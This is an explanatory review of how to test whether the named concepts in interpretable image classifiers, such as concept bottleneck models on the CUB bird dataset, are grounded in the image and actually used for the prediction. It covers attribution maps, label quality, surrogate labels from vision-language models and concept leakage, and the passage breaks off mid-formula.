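# Grounding and faithfulness of learned concepts in interpretable image classifiers

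## What grounding means in an interpretable image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, for example a species to a photograph of a bird. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which turn pixels into a label through millions of additions and multiplications. The intermediate numbers have no names that a person could check. Interpretable classifiers instead compute a set of readable concepts first, then use those to compute the label. Concepts are visual properties, parts or patterns, such as "curved beak". A concept score is the number a model outputs for how strongly a concept is present in an image.

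A concept is grounded when the visual content its name describes drives its score. The classifier's arithmetic doesn't guarantee this. A score named "curved beak" can instead respond to something that appears alongside curved beaks in the training photographs, such as a seashore, and the explanation shown to the user will look the same.

Much of the evidence comes from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Annotators labeled the photographs with 312 visual attributes and the positions of 15 body parts. Most concept models train on a reduced version with 112 attributes and class-level labels, so every photograph of a species has the same attribute labels, whether or not those attributes are visible in it.

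### One bird, three classifiers

Take a photograph of a male red-winged blackbird, a black bird with a red patch at the shoulder, perched among reeds.

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) classifies it in two steps. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern networks. A neural network $g$ maps the image $x$ to a list of concept scores $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and a second function $f$ maps the scores to a class. The blackbird might get 0.95 for "red wing", 0.97 for "black head" and 0.02 for "yellow belly". On CUB, $f$ is a single linear layer. Each species $y$ has a weight $a_{y,j}$ for each concept $j$ and a constant $d_y$, and its total is

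$$s_y = \sum_j a_{y,j}\,\hat{c}_j + d_y .$$

The classifier predicts the species with the highest total. If "red wing" has a score of 0.95 and a weight of 2 for "red-winged blackbird", it adds 1.9 to that species' total, and a user can see this directly.

The two functions can be trained independently, sequentially or jointly. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept labels, and $g$ learns separately to predict those labels. Sequential training fits $g$ first, then fits $f$ to the scores that $g$ produces. Joint training fits both at once by minimizing the class error plus $\lambda$ times the concept error, so when $\lambda$ is small, the concept scores can depart from the concept labels if that helps predict the class. With $\lambda = 0.01$ on CUB, Koh and colleagues' joint model predicted the wrong species for 19.9% of images, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.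 The joint model got only 3.1% of concept labels wrong.

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with stored feature vectors, each from a patch of a training photograph. The blackbird's shoulder would match a stored shoulder from another blackbird, and the network computes a weighted sum of such matches for each species. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the design and gives the example of a clay-colored sparrow whose head scores 3.954 for similarity to a stored head of the same species and 1.447 for similarity to the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Training uses only species labels, so the network has no named concepts such as "head", and a user has to look at the stored patch and decide which feature was being compared.

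Other models discover their concepts in the data. One is the Learnable Concept-Based Model, which De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, built without any concept labels. It treats each concept as a switch that is on or off with some probability, and it computes the class from a linear combination of the concepts. For the blackbird, concept 17 might be on. A person then looks through other images that turn concept 17 on, sees red shoulders, and writes "red wing" beside it. (Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal values as a few active features out of many, are another source of such concepts.)

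A concept can be named before or after the model learns to detect it, and the order affects what can go wrong. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on CBMs, separates methods that define a concept and then learn to detect it from methods that find a pattern and then name it. With the first kind, the detector may have learned something other than the named concept. With the second, the person who named the pattern may have looked at too few images to notice, for example, that concept 17 also switches on for red berries.

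### Attribution maps and Grad-CAM

Researchers mostly use attribution maps to find out where in an image a class or concept score comes from. An attribution map is a heat map that estimates how much each image location contributed to the score. The estimate depends on the attribution method, and two methods can produce different maps for the same score.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) presents a common method of the same name for convolutional networks. The late layers of such a network hold a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs.

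1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer.
2. Choose a score $y$, such as the score for "red wing", and compute its gradient with respect to every grid cell, that is, how much $y$ would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over each map. This gives one weight per map, $\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \partial y / \partial A^k_{ij}$, where $Z$ is the number of cells.
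4. Add the maps together with these weights and set negative values to zero: $L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$.
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph and lay it on top.

If one feature map is active on red patches and another on reeds, and only the reed map has a large positive weight for "red wing", the heat map for "red wing" has high values on the reeds.

Such maps can expose faults in a classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using image-search results, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

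The maps are also crude. In that study's networks, the grid had 14 by 14 cells, and the weights come from a linear approximation of everything between the feature maps and the score. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with a more direct measurement, in which they masked patches of the image and recorded how the class score changed. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254. This was higher than for the earlier methods they tested, but with a correlation this weak, a map could easily be wrong about a particular image.

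### Four questions about "red wing"

A user who reads "red wing: 0.95" next to the photograph is likely to assume several things at once. They need separate checks.

| Property | Question | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is the score high for birds with red wings and low for others? | Compare scores with labels |
| Localization | Does the model detect "red wing" at the wing? | Compare the concept's attribution map with the marked position of the wing |
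| Evidence dependence | Does the score fall when the red wing disappears, and fall less when something else does? | Blur the wing, then blur another region of similar size |
| Use | Does the predicted species depend on the score? | Change the score and watch the prediction, or try to reproduce the prediction from the scores alone |

A model can correctly predict that a concept is present without localizing it correctly. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) show a model that correctly predicts the inner side of a lampshade and the leg of a cat, but the attribution maps for these concepts peak on the lamp's stem and on the background.

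Localization does not establish evidence dependence either. Each layer of a deep network mixes information from neighboring positions, so the value at the wing's grid cell may depend on pixels all over the bird. A map can peak on the wing while the value there encodes the shape of the head. Testing what the value depends on requires changing the image, and the test needs a control because, as Yan and colleagues note, blurring any part of a photograph disturbs a network somewhat.

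A concept score for red wings can be perfectly grounded and still have a weight near zero in the class predictor. The model would then detect red wings well but hardly use that score to classify the image.

The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a CBM trains on photographs in which the red-winged blackbird is the only species with red wings, and in which every blackbird sits among reeds and no other bird does. The "red wing" label then coincides exactly with the presence of reeds, which are large and easy to detect. On test photographs from the same source, the trained model gives "red wing" a high score for every blackbird and a low score for every other bird. Its concept accuracy is 100%, but the attribution map for "red wing" highlights the reeds. Painting the wing black lowers the score only from 0.95 to 0.94, whereas erasing the reeds lowers it to 0.10.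 And because the scores for "black head" and "black belly" already identify the species, training has given "red wing" almost no weight, so setting its score to zero by hand does not change the prediction of "red-winged blackbird". A user who concludes that the model recognized the bird by its wing is therefore mistaken, even though the model predicts both the species and the wing color correctly.

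Real models produce milder versions of this. In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) describe a standard CBM with a concept named "forehead::gray", whose Grad-CAM map concentrates on the bird's underside. When they removed the head from the image, the model's probability for a gray forehead fell from 86.4% to 82.7%. This is one concept in one image, but the removal test agrees with the map, so the result is probably not an artifact of Grad-CAM.

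### Two meanings of "faithful"

The literature uses "faithfulness" in two senses. The older sense describes an explanation. Selvaraju and colleagues call a heat map faithful to a model to the extent that it accurately explains the function the model has learned. Newer work on CBMs often uses the word to describe a concept. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) call the part of a model that computes concept scores faithful if it minimizes the expected mismatch between its scores and the true concept labels on the images of the task. They note that papers on information leakage use the term differently.

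In the reed example, a heat map that highlights the reeds is a faithful explanation because the reeds produce the score, but the concept is still not grounded. A heat map that highlighted the wing would look better but misrepresent what produces the score.

From here on, "grounded" describes only concepts and "faithful" describes only explanations, even where a paper uses a different word. The papers' definitions do not always match these terms exactly. Under the definition of Schmalwasser and colleagues, a reed detector would count as faithful as long as reeds and red wings always occurred together in the task, because its scores would match the labels. Grounding also requires that the score come from the wing.

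Their paper also shows that high class accuracy is not enough reason to trust a model's concepts. They replaced the learned concepts with random combinations of a network's internal values, which have no meaning, and still got competitive class accuracy. With enough random combinations, a class predictor can in effect reconstruct the original values and classify from those.

### What an ungrounded score costs

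Much of the practical case for CBMs is that users can correct them by hand, which the literature calls intervention. A user who notices a wrong concept score can overwrite it, and the model recomputes the class without retraining. In an example from Knab and colleagues, a model wrongly detects a bed in a photograph of a living room, with a score of 0.8. Setting that score to zero changes the prediction from "bedroom" to "living room".

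Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the predicted concept values with the true labels. In their second task, the model graded arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. Correcting two concepts cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On CUB, correcting several groups of concepts also improved accuracy substantially.

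Whether this works for a particular score depends on what the score stands for. As Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, the class predictor learns the meaning of a score from the model's own scores during training. If the "curved beak" score follows cues to the species elsewhere in the image, the class predictor learns to use it as evidence of species. A person who inspects the beak and corrects the score then supplies a number with a different meaning from the one the predictor learned.

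When a concept score isn't based on the feature it names, a user who corrects it can make the prediction worse. For example, female red-winged blackbirds are brown and streaked and mostly lack the red patch, but class-level labels give them the same attributes as the rest of the species. A model could learn to give females a high "red wing" score based on head shape, and its class predictor could put a large weight on that score. The model might then identify a female correctly, but switch to some kind of sparrow when a user sees no red on the wing and sets the score to zero.

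When Koh and colleagues trained a joint X-ray model with very little weight on the concept loss, replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error. They concluded that class accuracy and concept accuracy together are not enough to predict how well such corrections will work. Higher accuracy after correction also doesn't establish that the original scores were grounded. On CUB, the corrected values are species-level labels, so they give the class predictor information about the species, and accuracy can rise even if the original scores came from the wrong part of the bird.

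Overwriting a score also does not change the evidence that the concept predictor uses, as Yan and colleagues point out, so the next photograph will produce the same mistake. Someone who only reads the scores has no warning of the error. A radiologist who sees "bone spur: 0.9" may search for a spur that did not affect the score.

### How the doubt arose

Koh and colleagues argued in 2020 that high concept accuracy indicates that a model's concepts line up with the real ones. They added in a footnote that a model can score well on a skewed validation set by exploiting spurious correlations. They also pasted the CUB birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared against one type of place in training and another in testing. Under this shift, concept bottleneck models (CBMs) got about 48 to 50% of species wrong, compared with 63% for an ordinary network. Their explanation was that many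 species share each concept, so each concept appears against many backgrounds in training and any one background is less useful for predicting it. However, the concept error was around 7%, more than double the figure on ordinary CUB, and the background probably still influenced the scores somewhat.

A year later, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained CBMs on the same two datasets and computed attribution maps from each concept score back to the pixels. They mainly used Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral image to the real one. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird. The map for "leg color" missed the leg, as did the maps from two other gradient-based methods. Joint and independent training gave the same results. The models had predicted these concepts correctly on the images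 used, so prediction errors do not explain the maps.

They also found leakage, where a concept score carries information about the class that the concept itself does not express. On the X-ray task, they trained models with a single concept in the bottleneck and compared them with a predictor that received the true value of that concept. For one of the ten concepts, the predictor given the true value had an error of 0.80. The jointly trained model had an error of 0.44 using only its score for that concept, close to the 0.42 it achieved with all ten concepts. To do that much better than the true value, the score must carry extra information about the arthritis grade. The independently trained model had an error of 0.79 and so showed no sign of leakage.

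The leakage measurement is the stronger of the two results. The heat maps came from only a handful of examples, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing attribution methods might not suit concept bottlenecks. In their abstract, they still claim that the concepts correspond to nothing meaningful in the image, which is a stronger claim than a few heat maps can support.

A follow-up, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), strengthened the suspicion. It used layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes a score backward through the network's layers to the pixels. Some concept maps again covered the whole bird, and others centered on the eye. For a photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow, one model produced similar maps for brown upperparts, a striped breast and a bill shorter than the head, although these are different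 parts of the bird. The models could also predict a concept when the body part it describes was not visible.

The CUB labels could explain much of this. All photographs of a species share one list of concepts, and the whole bird is good evidence of its species. As Saralajew and colleagues observe, a network that recognizes the species can therefore get every concept label right without examining a single wing or leg.

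## Checking the concept labels before training

### Labels from people

CUB's species-level labels began as judgments about single photographs. For each photograph, one worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, marked each of the 312 attributes as present or absent and gave a certainty from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definite). Koh and colleagues then labeled an attribute as present in every photograph of a species if workers had marked it present in most of them, and as absent in every photograph otherwise. They removed attributes that were present in too few species, which left 112.

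Saralajew and colleagues compared these labels with the workers' original judgments and found that they agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Workers' uncertainty explains little of the disagreement, since agreement rises only to about 84% on the roughly 55% of pairs where the worker was fully certain.

Some disagreements arise because the relevant part is out of view. A photograph of a swimming duck doesn't show its legs, but it is still labeled with the species' leg color. Other disagreements come from the vote, which erases differences between sexes and plumages. If 40% of a species' photographs show a striped breast, all of the species' photographs are labeled "absent" for that attribute. The workers also made mistakes. In one photograph that shows only a bird's head, the worker marked body and tail attributes as present.

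In 64 to 65% of the disagreements, the worker marked the attribute as present but the species-level label is "absent". Hidden parts should mostly produce the opposite pattern, so the vote and the workers' guesses probably account for more of the disagreements than hidden parts do.

A model that recognizes the species can score 100% on every concept by outputting that species' labels. Predicting only what the workers saw in each photograph would give a score of about 82%. The usual concept accuracy of around 95% is therefore a warning sign, because a model can only get that high by predicting attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the picture. The 82% is not an exact limit, since a detector without the workers' errors might match the species-level labels somewhat more often, but the gap is large. Standard CBMs that matched 95% of the species-level labels matched only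 81% of the per-image labels.

Training on the per-image labels removes the lookup but not the workers' errors. It seems to help with grounding, since detectors trained on species-level labels more often use the head as evidence for wings. Concept accuracy can still overstate how well such models detect concepts. A standard CBM trained and tested on per-image labels got 80% of them right, but its AUC was only 0.64. (The AUC is the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing.) Most attributes are absent from most photographs, so a detector can get much of its accuracy by answering "absent".

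### How far the true concepts get

Saralajew and colleagues estimated how well a classifier could identify the species if a detector got every attribute right. They trained logistic regression, a small neural network and boosted decision trees on the workers' per-image labels instead of predicted scores. They left out the species-level labels because each species has its own list, so the classifier would only have had to learn which list belongs to which species. The neural network did best, identifying 37.5% of the test photographs correctly. Using only the labels with the highest certainty made the result worse because it discarded too much information.

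Guessing among 200 species gives 0.5%, so the attributes carry a good deal of information. But widely used concept models report more than 70%.

The 37.5% is a reference point, not an upper limit. Cleaner labels would probably support a higher figure, since a single worker labeled each photograph. The labels are also binary, whereas a concept score can reflect that a wing is orange-red or that a beak curves only slightly, and a classifier can legitimately use this graded evidence. A CBM that gets 45% of species right is therefore no cause for concern, but one that gets 70% needs an explanation. The extra accuracy could come from graded evidence, from cues to the species elsewhere in the image, or from information that bypasses the concept scores, and the labels alone are not enough to determine which.

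### Labels borrowed from another dataset

Few tasks have concept labels, but a builder can learn the concepts from another dataset that has such labels, such as Broden, whose images are labeled for objects, parts, textures and colors. Post-hoc CBMs often do this. The builder takes an existing image network, keeps its weights fixed, and fits a linear layer that turns the network's internal values into concept scores. The builder then trains a class predictor on the concept scores for the actual task's images.

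The risk is covariate shift, where the images differ between the two datasets but the concept's meaning stays the same. "Striped" means the same thing for a shirt and a sparrow, but a network may represent the two so differently that the boundary between striped and plain shirts does not correctly separate striped birds from plain ones.

Schmalwasser and colleagues take a bound from the theory of domain adaptation to describe the damage:

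$$\text{error}_{\text{task}} \le \text{error}_{\text{borrowed}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \Omega + \lambda .$$

Here $d$ measures how different the two sets of images are, $\Omega$ allows for limited data, and $\lambda$ is the combined error of the best single detector for both datasets. If the concept means the same thing in both, $\lambda$ should be small. To estimate $d$, they train a classifier to tell from the network's internal values which dataset an image came from, and measure its error rate $\epsilon$ on new images. Then

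$$d \approx 2(1 - 2\epsilon).$$

The value of $d$ is 0 when the classifier can only guess ($\epsilon = 0.5$) and 2 when it never errs. The check needs no concept labels for the task, so it takes little effort to run before training.

The formula is often too loose to be useful as a bound. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time gives $d/2 = 0.9$, and the error cannot exceed 1. The estimate is better for ranking candidate datasets. Its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 in one set of synthetic tests and above 0.85 for transfers between CUB and Broden.

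The ranking can still mislead. The classifier may succeed because of image borders or resolution, which needn't affect the concept. The concepts may also differ slightly in meaning. To compare CUB with Broden, for example, Schmalwasser and colleagues had to match "upperparts" with "body". They also took the images that show a concept from the source dataset and the images without it from the target. This imitates a common situation, but it lets a detector separate the two groups by dataset and ignore the concept. Examples with and without the concept should come from the same dataset where possible.

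### What a trained class predictor hides

The synthetic tests used Elements, a dataset of drawn objects on a white background. Each object has a shape, a color and a texture, such as a red striped square. In the classification task, each image contains one object, and random guessing is about 3% accurate. Because the true concepts and the rule that turns them into a class are known, Schmalwasser and colleagues could evaluate every set of concepts in two ways. They trained a class predictor on the concept scores, as someone building a classifier normally would, and also applied the true rule to the same scores.

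| Images used to learn the concepts | Concept accuracy on those images | Concept accuracy on the task | Class accuracy, trained predictor | Class accuracy, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns from outside the domain | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |

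The trained predictor gets every class right in all four cases. It learns how the scores relate to the classes, whatever the scores measure, just as it can learn to classify from random concepts. With concepts learned from abstract patterns, a person who assumes each score measures the concept it is named after and applies the correct rule would be wrong four times out of five.

Concept accuracy on the task is a better guide than class accuracy, but it can also mislead. In the second row it is only 70%, lower than for the abstract patterns, yet the true rule works almost perfectly. The learned direction in the network's internal space nearly coincides with the true one (a cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.47 for the abstract patterns). The scores probably order the images correctly but have the cutoff in the wrong place. A few labeled images are enough to correct the cutoff, whereas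 a concept with the wrong direction has to be learned again.

### Labels from vision-language models

Another way to avoid hand labeling is to have a vision-language model label the task's own images. Labels that come from another model are called surrogate labels. The images match the task, but the labels contain the vision-language model's mistakes.

In Label-free CBM, a language model proposes concepts for the classes. The method then uses CLIP, a network that maps images and texts to vectors in a shared space, to compute the cosine similarity between each image's vector and each concept's vector. The concept layer learns to reproduce these similarities. Sharpening them reduces the influence of low values, which are mostly noise.

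The vision-language-guided CBM (VLG-CBM) uses Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts any phrase as a search term. Given an image and the phrase "red wing", the detector returns boxes with confidence values. The label is 1 if the confidence of at least one box passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Other methods ask a model that answers questions about images a yes-or-no question about each concept, and use the probability of "yes" as the label.

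All of these make errors. How much an error matters depends on which images it falls on. For a linear concept layer on a fixed network, Schmalwasser and colleagues derive a condition for when wrong labels do no harm. Standard training adjusts the weight of a feature in proportion to the average of (prediction − label) × (feature value), and it ends when this average is zero for every feature. But training has made it zero for the surrogate labels $\tilde{c}$. For the true labels $c^*$, the average that remains for feature $f_j$ is

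$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c}(x) - c^*(x))\, f_j(x)\big].$$

If this is zero for every feature, training on the surrogate labels gives the same concept as training on the true ones. That happens when the labels are correct or when their errors have no systematic relation to any feature.

Take four images and a "water" feature that is 1 for the two images with water. Only the first image contains a boat.

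| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Water" feature | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| True "boat" label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Label set A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Error in A × "water" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Label set B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Error in B × "water" | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Set A has one error and set B has two, but set A does more damage here. When trained on the true labels, a linear detector that has only the "water" feature gives both water images a score of 0.5, since one of the two has a boat. It gives them the same score when trained on set B, but training on set A raises both scores to 1, making it a water detector.

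The two errors in set B cancel only on this feature. If the network also has a "sail" feature with the values 1, 0, 0, 0, the sum for that feature is −1, and training on set B makes sails count as evidence against boats. The condition has to hold for all features at once, which is unlikely when the labels come from a model that has learned its own associations between boats and water.

### Random errors are not free either

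When Schmalwasser and colleagues flipped 25% of the true labels in Elements at random, the resulting concepts were still 98% accurate. Random errors did much more damage on CUB. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary CBMs after flipping some of the concept labels at random. Species accuracy fell from 74.3% with clean labels to 50.4% with 20% of labels flipped, and to 4.0% with 40% flipped. On AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, the loss was smaller, at 9.4 points with 30% flipped.

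The condition describes averages over unlimited data and a simple linear layer, but a network trained on a few thousand photographs can memorize some of the wrong labels. Random flips also don't strictly meet the condition, because a flip can only lower a label of 1 or raise a label of 0. Flips pull average labels toward one half, but as long as fewer than half of the labels flip, images with the concept still have the higher average label, and a detector with enough data can find the right boundary.

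Rare concepts often have too little data, so wrong positive labels can outnumber correct ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 photographs show a blue crown. If 10% of the labels flip, 18 of those 20 photographs keep their label and 98 others gain it, so only 18 of the 116 positive labels are correct. Park and colleagues found that the damage from flipped labels was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts, which lost more accuracy than average. With 40% of labels flipped, these concepts were only 39.6% accurate, compared with 98.6% for the rest. They also mattered most for classification, making up all five of the most influential concepts for 189 of the 200 species.

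Correcting the predicted concepts after training does not undo the harm from wrong labels. When Park and colleagues replaced every predicted concept with its true value, species accuracy was 99.8% for the model trained on clean labels and 53.1% for the one trained with 40% of labels flipped. They also tried sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favors weights whose loss changes little when the weights change slightly. With 20% of labels flipped, it raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2%, which recovers only a small part of the accuracy lost to the flipped labels.

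Human labeling errors are often systematic. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the example of an annotator who records red wings as brown because of the lighting, the zoom or the viewing angle. Such errors depend on what the image looks like, so a detector can learn to repeat them and label red wings in shade as brown.

### How surrogate labels did on Elements

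With surrogate labels, the trained class predictor again got nearly every image right, whatever the quality of the concepts.

| Labels used for training | Concept accuracy on the task | Class accuracy, trained predictor | Class accuracy, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random flips | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP similarities | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Similarities from DINOv3, another image encoder | 58% | 100% | 78% |
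| Grounding DINO detections | 85% | 100% | 4% |

In the last row, Grounding DINO has the best concept accuracy of the three labeling models but a class accuracy barely above chance. It mostly failed to find the concepts that were present. Its concept accuracy is still high because the average also counts every concept it correctly leaves out. Its class accuracy is low because the true rule needs the object's shape, color and texture together.

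The 4% is not a reliable estimate for photographs because, as Schmalwasser and colleagues point out, Grounding DINO learned from natural images and this test used geometric shapes on white backgrounds. Even on these shapes, it labeled "triangle" and "blue" without error. The row is better evidence of how completely a trained predictor can mask bad labels than of how bad the detector is.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose measuring the harmful errors directly, by correlating a model's labeling errors with the network's features. On Elements, the average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Choosing by this criterion alone would favor Grounding DINO, although its concepts did worst under the true rule. The differences are tiny, and an average over many features can hide a strong correlation with a few important ones. The correlation can help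 show that errors are systematic, but comparing models also requires considering the size of the errors.

In the same analysis of 50 CUB concepts, all three models made errors that had statistically significant correlations with the network's features, while random flips produced only about as many such correlations as expected by chance. So unfamiliar drawings alone do not explain the systematic errors.

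### CLIP scores on natural photographs

CLIP's errors may come from inferring a part from the class of object in the image. For example, it may give a photograph of a bird a high score for "beak" even when the beak isn't visible. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP's score for a part depends on the part itself. They compared images of a class with the part visible, images of the same class without it, and images of another class that never has it.

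On CUB, the average CLIP score was 15.58 with the part visible, 15.61 with it missing, and 12.73 for the other class. The score depended on the class and hardly at all on whether the part was visible. In half of the comparisons within a class, the images without the part scored higher, as would be expected by chance. On ImageNet (everyday objects) and MonumAI (architectural styles), this happened in 40% of comparisons. Kazmierczak and colleagues call the problem concept hallucination. Part of the failure rate may come from framing, because images in which a part is missing are more often close-ups, which they suspect raises CLIP's score.

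The proposed remedy, CHILI, breaks CLIP's score into parts without retraining the network. CLIP's image encoder divides the picture into patches and processes them in layers, each with several attention heads that pass information between patches. The score is approximately a sum of contributions, one for each combination of layer, head and patch.

1. Smooth each head's map of contributions, to remove isolated patches that hold information about the whole image.
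2. Compare the map with hand-drawn outlines of the concept on a set of training images.
3. Give more weight to heads whose maps overlap well with the outlines.
4. Add up the weighted contributions, and use this sum as the concept score. The remainder counts as context.

The improvement is small. For telling images with a part from images of the same class without it, the AUC rose from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet and from 0.550 to 0.587 on MonumAI. On CUB it rose from 0.485 to 0.533, which is still close to guessing, so the scores aren't good enough to serve as labels for bird parts. CBMs built on the new scores lost less than one percentage point of class accuracy on each dataset. The method also needs outlines that many builders won't have.

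### Model-made labels against expert labels

Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* They gave three labeling models the same list of concepts that experts had used, so that only the labels differed. The table gives precision (the share of a model's positive labels that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives it finds), both averaged over categories so that common answers don't dominate.

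| Labeling model | Shapes3d (rendered objects) | CelebA (faces) | CUB (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

No model labels every dataset well, and a builder can't infer label quality on one dataset from another. The poor results on Shapes3d fit those on Elements, since both datasets consist of synthetic images. But CelebA consists of natural images of faces, and the best model on it had a precision of only 69%.

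Grounding DINO's result on CUB seems suspiciously good. The 112-concept version of CUB normally has species-level labels, and people who looked at the photographs agreed with those labels on only 82% of pairs. A detector working from the photograph alone should not agree with them much better than people did, so information about the species may have influenced the result. For example, the prompt template that Debole and colleagues used for LLaVA has a field for the image's class.

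They then trained CBMs on the model-made labels. On CUB, a label-free CBM had a class F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.69 of a CBM trained on expert labels, but its concept AUC was 0.25, compared with 0.91. VLG-CBM had a concept AUC of 0.79, probably because its labels agreed best with the expert ones. An AUC of 0.25 is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which is odd for an average over 112 concepts, so the ranking of the models is safer to rely on than the values.

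Some labeling methods deliberately use the class. *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to propose concepts for each class. An image gets a positive label for a concept only if the concept is on the list for the image's class and the CLIP similarity exceeds 0.20. The first requirement prevents absurd labels, such as hooves on an airplane. But if "a tail" is on the list for horses and not for birds, a bird with a visible tail gets the label 0. To reproduce such labels, the detector has to recognize the class. The method had higher class accuracy than eight other CBMs on all 11 datasets tested, but because the labels contain class information, this is weak evidence that its concepts are grounded.

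### Auditing a label set

A builder can check most of this before training the concept model, with a sample of images and a few days of labeling.

1. Read the concept list and delete everything a photograph cannot show. Among the concepts that language models had proposed for CUB, Debole and colleagues found "a Mohs hardness of 10", "a loud, harsh cry" and "a trackpad or mouse".
2. Find out what information the labeler had. Check whether all images of a class have identical labels, and whether the class appears in the prompt or in the labeling rule. If it does, high concept accuracy may only mean that the model recognizes the class.
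3. Draw a few hundred images at random from the task, and add some for rare concepts. Have two people label each image without knowing its class, with "cannot see" as a possible answer. If the two often disagree about a concept, define it more clearly or drop it.
4. Compare the label set with this sample, one concept at a time. Use precision and recall, because average accuracy hides a labeler that nearly always answers "absent".
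5. Look for patterns in the errors. Sort the wrong labels by class, background, viewpoint and lighting. With a fixed network, also correlate the errors with its features, then shuffle the errors among the images and repeat. In a sample of 200 images, chance alone produces an average correlation of about 0.06.
6. For a borrowed dataset, train a classifier to tell its images from those of the task, and prefer the dataset for which this is hardest. Then test the concept detector on the hand-labeled sample.
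7. If enough images have reliable labels of their own, train a simple classifier to predict the class from those labels. Its accuracy is the counterpart of the 37.5% on CUB, and a CBM that does much better needs closer inspection.
8. Relabel or drop the concepts that fail, starting with the rare ones, where even a low error rate can leave most of the positive labels wrong.

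## Testing whether class predictions depend on the stated concepts

Good concept labels do not guarantee that the class prediction depends on the concepts. In an extreme case, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a CBM on Shapes3D, the dataset of computer-drawn scenes, to predict an object's shape with only its possible colors and sizes as concepts. Every shape occurs in every color and size, so a classifier that used only these concepts would have to guess among four shapes. The CBM got the shape right in 100% of images, so information about the shape must have reached the class predictor inside the numbers labeled "color" and "size". Neither accuracy figure reveals this, because the CBM also got every color and size right.

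### How class information gets past the concepts

This leakage can occur through the exact values of the concept scores. A red wing is either present or absent, but its score can be any number between 0 and 1. If a model consistently gives "red wing" 0.93 for one species and 0.97 for another, a user reads both as "present", while the class predictor can use the difference to tell the species apart. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues traced leakage to such graded scores in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Margeloiu and colleagues reported leakage in jointly trained CBMs the same year. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed hard CBMs, whose class predictor receives only a 0 or a 1 for each concept.

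Hard scores remove the fine detail, but a pattern of zeros and ones can still identify a species. Eight binary scores are enough in principle to tell 200 species apart, since $2^8 = 256$, and the usual CUB models have 112 scores.

The size of the scores can also carry class information. Before conversion to a probability, a CBM's concept score is usually the product of a weight vector $w_j$ and a feature vector $g(x)$ that all concepts share:

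$$w_j^\top g(x) = \|w_j\|\,\|g(x)\|\cos\theta_j .$$

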